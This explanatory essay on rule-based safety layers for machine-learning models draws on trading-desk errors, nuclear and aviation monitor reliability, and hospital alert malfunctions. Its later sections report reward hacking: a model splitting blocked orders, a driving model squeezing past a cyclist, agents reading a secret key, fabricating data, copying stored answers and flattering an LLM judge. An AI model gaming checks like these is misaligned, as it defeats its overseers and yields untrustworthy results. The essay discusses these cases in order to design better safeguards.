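The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the $2 billion hard limit on a single stock was roughly 12,000 times the average order. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same limit in London would have blocked the entire order. Citigroup added it there eleven days after the error and cut the single-stock limit to $250 million.

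Missing price data also caused two checks to fail together. The trader had checked the basket's value on the screen, but the system couldn't obtain the index price and used −1 instead. Multiplying 58 million units by −1 gave −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. The soft limit on the basket also lacked the data to calculate a value, so its warning contained only a message that the total could not be found. A safer design would block any order whose value the layer can't calculate.

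During trading, another check suspended sales of any stock whose price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. The threshold had been 5% until March 2020, when a trading desk raised it because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next two years. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

The staff who monitored trading did no better than Knight's. The usual team was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software hid most of the alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order.

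### What carries over to machine learning

A hard limit works the same way whether a model, a person or a faulty router produced the order. The two cases therefore give good evidence about where to place limits and how to enforce them, but none about how often a model would make such mistakes.

Soft limits work less well when a model trades without supervision, because nobody reads the warnings. The developer has to decide in advance whether each warning stops the order, refers it to a person or does nothing. ESMA recommends making traders do some work to dismiss a warning, such as entering the order again. This resembles the deliberately inconvenient stop in the warfarin trial, but it would not slow down a model, which can resubmit an order in milliseconds.

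A model could also get around a hard limit by accident. If its training rewards completed trades, it may learn to split a large order that would be blocked into ten smaller ones that pass. ESMA wants firms to prevent human traders from splitting blocked orders in this way. For a model, the layer of checks has to prevent this by adding up the orders.

### Running totals

A limit on the size of each order does not restrict how many orders a system can send. With a cap of €2 million per order, a model that places an order for €1.5 million of shares every second buys €900 million in ten minutes without breaking the cap.

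For child orders, the layer can compare the total with the parent order:

shares already traded + shares in open orders + shares in the new order ≤ size of the parent order

Suppose a firm has a parent order for 10,000 shares, has bought 9,000 and has open orders for another 800. A new child order for 500 would bring the total to 10,300, so the layer rejects it. This check would have stopped Power Peg. Part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. ESMA now expects firms to check parent orders, individual child orders and the running total of child orders.

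The total has to include open orders because trade confirmations take time to arrive. RTS 6 requires firms to count each order as soon as they send it. If a system sends 600 orders a second and confirmations take half a second, a layer that counts only completed trades will be about 300 orders behind.

A position limit should also count purchases and short sales separately. Knight's unwanted positions were $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short, so the net total was only $350 million, about 5% of the gross total of $6.65 billion. A limit on the net total would have been triggered far too late. A firm also needs to track the total across all its models, since ten models that each stay within a €10 million limit can together build up a €100 million position in the same company.

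Limits on the number of messages and repeated trades can catch a loop even when the amounts are small, but only if they are switched on. In May 2021, according to the PRA, Citigroup's system sent about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. Four months earlier, staff had switched off a check that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. The disabled checks raised no alerts, and the exchange noticed the problem instead. Citigroup had generated 1,066,493 child orders by the time it stopped them.

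### When a block increases risk

Stopping is usually the right response to a runaway program like Knight's, but it can be a mistake when a firm is trying to reduce its risk, because the firm keeps whatever it already holds. For example, a model might buy €50 million of one bank's shares and hedge them with an order to sell short €50 million of a similar bank's. If a kill switch cancels the short sale before it is filled, the firm still holds the shares but has no hedge, and a 3% fall in bank shares would cost it €1.5 million.

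The PRA described a similar case at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to place matching orders to buy and sell them at the day's closing price. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected both. Staff saw only that the purchase had been rejected. They split that order in two and bought 2 million shares in the closing auction without a matching sale. This pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The limit worked correctly on each order, but neither order was safe without the other. A layer that records which orders belong together can hold or release both.

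Another remedy is to let a firm close positions even after it has reached a limit, but this exception needs its own limit. The $58 million basket in 2022 was a hedge, meant to offset part of an exposure that the trader expected to be about $1.075 billion. If the layer had exempted every sale from its limits because the desk needed to sell, it would have passed the whole $444 billion. A safer exception allows a sale only up to the size of the position it offsets, which would have blocked the mistaken order but not the intended one.

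Even this works only if the layer can recognise a hedge. Citigroup's exposure came from futures (contracts to trade at a later date) on a global share index, and the trader hedged it by selling individual European shares. Checking each stock separately would count those sales as new short positions, so the layer would need to calculate the combined risk of the futures and the shares.

RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. A firm whose model trades hundreds of stocks therefore needs staff or a simpler program ready to take over the model's positions when someone presses the kill switch.

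## How incomplete rules fail and how gaps are found

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs and 1 in 1,000 of them, or 100, would do harm. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A rule layer with 95% coverage stops 95 of the harmful outputs and misses 5. It also blocks 2% of the safe outputs, about 2,000, and 1 in 1,000 of these false blocks does harm, for instance because a patient waits too long for a drug. That adds about 2 cases:

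| Harm per 100,000 outputs | No layer | 95% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harms | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Harm from false blocks | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 7 | 52 |

The last column applies if the model's errors shift towards ones that no rule forbids. The result also depends on how often false blocks do harm. If 1 in 20 did, they would cause about 100 cases of harm, more than the 95 that the layer prevents.

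*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that correspond to these figures. The safety gain is the difference between the system without its monitor and with it, here 100 − 7 = 93 cases. The residual hazard is the difference between the monitored system and an ideal model, here 7 cases. The availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor, here the 2,000 safe outputs it blocked.

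### Why better training can lower coverage

It would be convenient to measure coverage once and reuse the figure. If retraining cut the harmful outputs from 100 to 20, a layer that misses 5% would then miss only 1. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this reasoning illusory, because coverage depends on which mistakes the model makes. Here is an invented case in which it goes wrong:

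| | Harmful outputs that break a rule | Harmful outputs that break none | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| After retraining | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The model makes a fifth as many harmful proposals as before, but twice as many get through.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate monitor braked when its laser sensor indicated a coming crash. The team saved the network at several stages of training, ran each version through the same scenarios without the monitor, and replayed the runs to see which crashes the monitor would have prevented. Further training could lower the monitor's coverage, and could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the network safer by itself.

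The car was primitive and the team stopped training early, so the experiment is evidence that the effect exists but not that it is common. Even so, it means that engineers have to measure the layer's coverage again when they retrain the model, although, as described earlier, they don't have to verify the layer's code again.

### Why two failure rates cannot be multiplied

If a model fails in 1 situation in 1,000 and the check behind it also fails in 1 in 1,000, multiplying the two gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. This is correct only if the failures are independent.

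Now suppose that 1% of situations involve thick fog, that the model and the check each fail 10% of the time in fog, and that neither fails in clear weather. Each still has an overall failure rate of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But they fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of situations, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, review experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. Some inputs are hard for every program, so one program's failure makes another's more likely. The probability that both fail is

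pA × pB + covariance

where pA and pB are the two failure rates and the covariance measures how far the same situations are difficult for both. In the fog example it is 0.000099, about 99 times the product. Engineers can estimate each failure rate by testing, but they rarely have an estimate of the covariance.

### A simple check that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for a complex system backed by a very simple one. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no faults.

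For the backup, they replace the failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever make it fail. If pA is the probability that the complex system fails when needed and qB is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, then

probability that both fail ≤ pA × qB

The argument has four steps:

1. The plant is in danger only if both systems fail on the same occasion.
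2. The simple system can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
4. The probability of danger is then at most the probability that the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same in fog as in sunshine, so for given values of pA and qB it has no bearing on whether the main system fails on a particular occasion. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

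With pA at 1 in 1,000 and qB at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm, which is closer to an output rule layer. If the main system does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, a dangerous action gets past the monitor at most once in a million hours on average. This assumes that another part of the system responds safely to the alarm.

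A monitor also adds a risk of false alarms, which the main system does not reduce. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want either very strong evidence that the monitor never raises a false alarm, such as evidence that the chance of a relevant fault is 1 in a million, or a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. Good test results can relax the first requirement.

In practice, nobody knows pA and qB exactly. Littlewood and Povyakalo address this uncertainty in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, and Littlewood and Rushby summarize the method as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. For example, an engineer who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that qB is below the same figure, can be 85% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million.

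### Correct code and complete rules

A "perfect" monitor in this argument catches every dangerous failure. A mathematical proof that a monitor's code matches its written specification does not show that the monitor is perfect, because the specification may omit a dangerous failure.

This matters a great deal for rule layers. A layer with 95% coverage is certain to miss some harmful outputs, so it is imperfect and qB is 1. The bound is then just pA, which is no better than having no layer. Engineers can still apply the bound to the part of the harm that the rules address. In the opening example, with a 1% chance that the code is faulty, the expected number of missed harms per 100,000 outputs is at most

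95 × 0.01 + 5 ≈ 6

Proving the code faultless would remove only about 1 of the 6. The other 5 break no rule, so removing them takes new rules.

Tsai and colleagues report a similar pattern in 30 trials of CORE, a system that works out safety boundaries from camera images and keeps a four-legged robot within them. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

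A rule can also be wrong about an unusual situation. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor on the aircraft triggered a reset that blanked their instrument displays for a while. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked as specified. The fault was in the rule, which assumed that an aircraft would never roll so fast.

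### Common-cause failures

The bound also leaves out faults that affect both the main system and its check, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for the probability of such a fault, and assume that it always defeats both:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × qB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the same pA and qB as before, the total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from common causes. If engineers improved both systems until pA and qB were 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. Past a certain point, further work on the model or the check barely lowers the total unless it also removes shared faults.

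Shared data are the most familiar cause, as with the stuck glucose sensor and Citigroup's missing index price. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop:

- 0.3 metres during a delay of 0.25 seconds;
- 0.45 metres of braking at 1.6 metres per second squared;
- a margin of 0.2 metres.

A pallet now limits the reliable clearance to 0.8 metres, so the layer should reject the command. But if the map is out of date and does not show the pallet, the planner proposes a shortcut and a check that uses the same map approves it. The layer could also test the map's age and quality, and reject any command that depends on old data.

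Separate sensors don't remove mistakes in the design. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. Both had known faults, and the one it chose could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the warning system was designed to discard that warning unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

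Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers ignored the separate device to avoid false alarms. Both protections failed because of a mistake in the definition of a healthy computer. Littlewood and Rushby recommend a rule about how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight and is unlikely to cause false alarms.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model that predicts the future and a model that evaluates actions can fail together if they learn from the same data or share internal representations. This can happen even if the system's design shows them as separate modules.

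### How optimisation finds gaps

Training can lead a model straight to the harmful outputs that the rules permit. Suppose developers reward a driving model for saving time, and a rule layer forbids speeding, crossing a solid line and touching anything. The car comes up behind a cyclist:

| Option | Seconds saved | Breaks a rule | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay well behind | 0 | No | No |
| Wait for a wide gap, then pass | 4 | No | No |
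| Squeeze past, 20 centimetres away | 8 | No | Yes |
| Cross the solid line | 9 | Yes | Yes |

A model trained without the layer learns to cross the line, but one trained with it learns to squeeze past the cyclist because that is the best-rewarded option left. A model that picked one of the three permitted options at random would endanger the cyclist a third of the time, but the trained model does so every time. Adding a penalty for interventions, which worked well in the experiments described earlier, would not help here because squeezing past triggers no intervention. For the same reason, the layer's log would show no sign of a problem.

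Engineers could require a gap of 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist. Training would then favour the next best permitted option, which might be to drive close behind the cyclist until they pull over. Engineers could deal with both problems by making the training penalty for frightening a cyclist larger than the reward for the time saved.

Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from constraints that designers left implicit, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The cyclist example involves both. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), reward hacking requires no deception or intent to evade a check. AI agents try alternatives far faster than people do, so they can encounter omissions that people never did.

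A planner that relies on predictions can also exploit errors in them. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a planner compares 100 paths, the path with the best predicted result is likely to be one whose prediction is too optimistic, and a rule layer that uses the same predictions will pass it. Similarly, a portfolio optimiser favours stocks whose risk the data understate.

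Several recent experiments with software agents found this kind of behaviour:

- In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents improved themselves using scores from another language model. One agent's score rose although its precision at identifying defects did not change at all. The whole gain came from wording that suited the judge, and the agent broke no rule to get it.
- *Tmax* (2026) reports two clear cases after reinforcement learning. In one, an agent that was supposed to break a cipher read the secret key directly. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then made up placeholder files and wrote the invoice data by hand. Both attempts scored zero.
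- *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair faulty systems, counts deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting repair as an exploit.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about rule layers in cars, hospitals and markets, because their checks graded the agents' work rather than blocking it. But the same incentive to exploit gaps in the checks exists wherever developers reward a model for results and a fixed set of checks determines what counts as acceptable.

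Rules that check each output separately can also miss downstream or combined effects. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slightly assertive merge that causes no collision but makes the vehicles behind brake one after another. Similarly, ten holdings can each stay within a cap and still lose value together.

### Trusting a checked output

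A person who reviews outputs may examine them less carefully after a rule layer has passed them. In the following invented example, a pharmacist working without a layer catches 60% of harmful orders. With a layer, the pharmacist assumes that an order without a warning is safe, and catches only 10% of those that get through:

| | Harmful orders reaching the pharmacist | Caught by the pharmacist | Reaching patients |
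|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Layer with 95% coverage | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Layer with 50% coverage | 50 | 5 | 45 |

At 95% coverage, the layer is well worth having even though the pharmacist has become careless, but at 50%, patients are worse off than with no layer. The pharmacist cannot notice the drop in coverage, because the dangerous orders that the layer misses arrive without a warning in both cases.

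The drop from 60% to 10% is an assumption, and the true effect will vary with the person and the task. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of software that advises clinicians, reports that serious lapses attributed to such systems have harmed some patients. It distinguishes errors in the software from mistakes that a poor interface encourages users to make.

Part of the problem is that a tick on a screen gives the user little information. Tsai and colleagues write that passing a check shows only that an action satisfied a particular version of the requirement, using particular evidence, at a particular time. A better display would list what the layer checked, such as drug interactions and allergies, and what it could not check, such as the dose for a patient with no recent kidney test.

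### Alerts that stopped or misfired in a Boston hospital

Rules that work at launch can stop working later. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Those rules produced reminders for doctors and did not block a model's outputs, but rules that check a model's outputs depend on the same kinds of codes and software.

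| What went wrong | Effect | Duration | Estimated alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code for the heart drug amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 | No thyroid-test reminder for patients with the new code | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing |
| Someone added two unfinished conditions to a rule about lead tests | No reminder for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 missing |
| A software upgrade contained a programming error | Many reminders appeared for the wrong patients | A few days | 859,182 extra |
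| A drug-classification service failed after a restart | Patients already taking a drug to prevent clots got a reminder to start one | 19 days | 69,592 extra |

The team used the alert counts before and after each fault to estimate how many alerts to expect. The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so the faults affected far fewer patients than alerts.

The amiodarone fault was hard to see because it developed slowly. The drug can damage the thyroid, so the rule called for a yearly test once a patient had taken it for a year. Patients already taking it kept the old code and still got reminders. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers found the fault by chance while demonstrating the software,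 and the hospital corrected it the next day.

After that discovery, the team plotted the daily number of alerts for all 201 active rules and found the lead-test fault on the graphs. The two extra conditions concerned the child's sex and smoking status. Nobody had filled in which values should match, so the conditions were always false and the rule never applied. The engineers' log had no entry for the change, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore backup tapes to find out what happened.

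Users almost immediately reported both faults that produced extra alerts. After the upgrade, for example, a healthy two-month-old boy's record displayed alerts recommending mammograms. Missing alerts drew no such attention, even those for lead tests, which Massachusetts law requires for young children. This is a serious weakness for any organisation that relies on complaints to find faults, because a missing alert is usually more dangerous than an extra one.

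Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 senior doctors in charge of hospital software. All but 2 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only 9 through ongoing testing. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so these figures may not represent American hospitals in general.

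*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports that the same patterns recurred across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving how a patient takes a drug, including missing and false alerts. A common cause was a list that wrongly included routes by which a drug does not reach the whole body.

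### Limits that go out of date

A worn brake in a car is the equivalent of a changed drug code. A rule-based layer calculates stopping distances from the braking force that engineers measured when the car was new, and its code does not change as the brakes wear.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested this with a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten obstacles. The layer kept the vehicle at least its braking distance from each obstacle:

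braking distance = mass × speed² / (2 × braking force)

In the simulation's units, a vehicle with a speed of 2, a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2 needs a distance of 1 to stop. If the braking force falls to 1, the vehicle needs a distance of 2, but a layer that still uses the old force lets it come within 1.

The team varied the vehicle's mass and the forces without updating the layer. The vehicle crashed mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. Updating the layer's values eliminated the collisions at every setting tested, without retraining the model. With weak brakes, the updated layer intervened more often because the vehicle needed more room.

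Stolz and colleagues propose linking the layer to the engineers' other models of the vehicle, so that the rule updates automatically when the recorded braking force changes. Nobody would have to remember to update the rule, but a person or sensor would still have to measure the worn brakes.

### Looking for gaps before deployment

Hazard analysis can reveal missing rules as well as supply limits. Littlewood and Rushby advise writing rules from the safety requirements of the whole system rather than the specifications of its components, because a system can be in danger while every component meets its specification. The fuel-distribution rule is an example of a rule based on whole-system requirements.

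Tsai and colleagues suggest testing with pairs of nearly identical scenes. In their example, a household robot has to move a lamp near a glass pitcher. In one scene the lamp's cord is free, and in the other it is caught around the pitcher's handle, so moving the lamp would pull the pitcher off the table. If the robot behaves the same way in both, it is probably missing a rule about cords. But someone has to think of cords to design this test, and hazard analysis can't reveal a danger that nobody on the team imagines. Similarly, Ma and colleagues point out that better calibrating a learned model's probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent.

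Engineers can plant errors to measure how many known dangers the layer catches. If they feed it 200 harmful outputs and it stops 190, the estimated coverage is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 98%. That interval accounts only for chance, so true coverage could be far lower if the planted outputs are cruder than the model's real mistakes. A larger test would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct this error.

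A planted test can also expose cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a faulty test case that no honest agent could pass. Some agents passed it by finding stored results from earlier runs and copying the expected answer.

Hospitals plant errors by entering simulated orders for imaginary patients. The test described earlier, in which 69% of high-priority drug pairs produced an alert, worked this way. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* instead used real mistakes from a children's hospital. Five years after the hospital introduced its ordering software, pharmacists entered the orders containing those mistakes into a test copy of the software to see whether it now guarded against them. They graded the protection on five levels, from none to a hard stop.

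Simulated orders are good at finding dead rules and missing drug pairs. They can't show how a busy doctor would respond to the alert, and a score based only on dangerous orders doesn't measure false blocks. The test copy of the system may also differ from the live one. A hospital that knows which orders to expect could fix its rules for those orders and leave others uncovered.

### Looking for gaps in use

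In a silent trial, the checking layer runs on real outputs and records what it would have done, but doesn't act, so engineers can count false blocks without harming anyone. Terrosi and colleagues used a similar method on recorded drives. They logged every alert with the brakes disconnected, then let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the crash by luck.

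A silent trial can't show what would have followed an intervention, such as whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. It is also a poor way to find rare missed harms. At the opening example's rate of 5 per 100,000, a trial of 10,000 outputs has about a 39% chance of including at least one, and engineers will recognise it only if they record what happened afterwards.

Once the layer is active, operators can use its log of interventions to find rules that have stopped working. The lead-test fault stopped about 208 alerts a day, so even one day without any should have prompted an investigation. Rare alerts are harder to monitor. A rule that applies once a month on average has about a 5% chance of not applying for three months even if it works. Rules against the rarest disasters normally produce no alerts, so they may need regular tests with planted cases.

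A change in the intervention rate doesn't always indicate a problem. In the experiment by Stolz and colleagues, the layer intervened more often when the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often or more often. Overrides are just as ambiguous, because a doctor may dismiss a wrong alert or a correct one. The most important limitation is that a log of interventions omits missed harms, since the layer did nothing when they occurred.

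Incident reviews find missed harms only after the event, as with the flaw in Cruise's fallback, which came to light after the collision. Reviews also overlook harm that nobody connects with the system, such as lead poisoning that doctors discover years after a missed test. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) suggests that when a model has exploited a loophole, reviewers should ask what the task left unspecified that made the exploit the best response. The answer may reveal a class of missing rules, whereas a rule against the exact behaviour may only lead the model to another loophole.

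### Testing after every change

Wright and colleagues recommend testing both old and new rules in the live system after any rule change or major software upgrade. They also recommend that someone other than the rule's writer run the tests. Such testing could have caught the lead-test fault, which may have begun when an engineer opened the wrong rule and then tested only the one they had meant to edit.

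They also recommend continuous monitoring of outside services, such as the one that classified drugs, and software that lists every rule that depends on a code before anyone changes it. Such software could have prevented the amiodarone fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* adds changes in medical advice, working practices and hospital policy to the list of causes, so a rule can need revision even when no software has changed.

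Retraining a model can also open gaps in the rules that check its outputs. The old tests can confirm that every rule still works, but they can't show whether the new model makes mistakes that the rules don't cover. Engineers therefore also need a fresh sample of the new model's outputs, including ones that passed every rule, and people who can judge which outputs would do harm.
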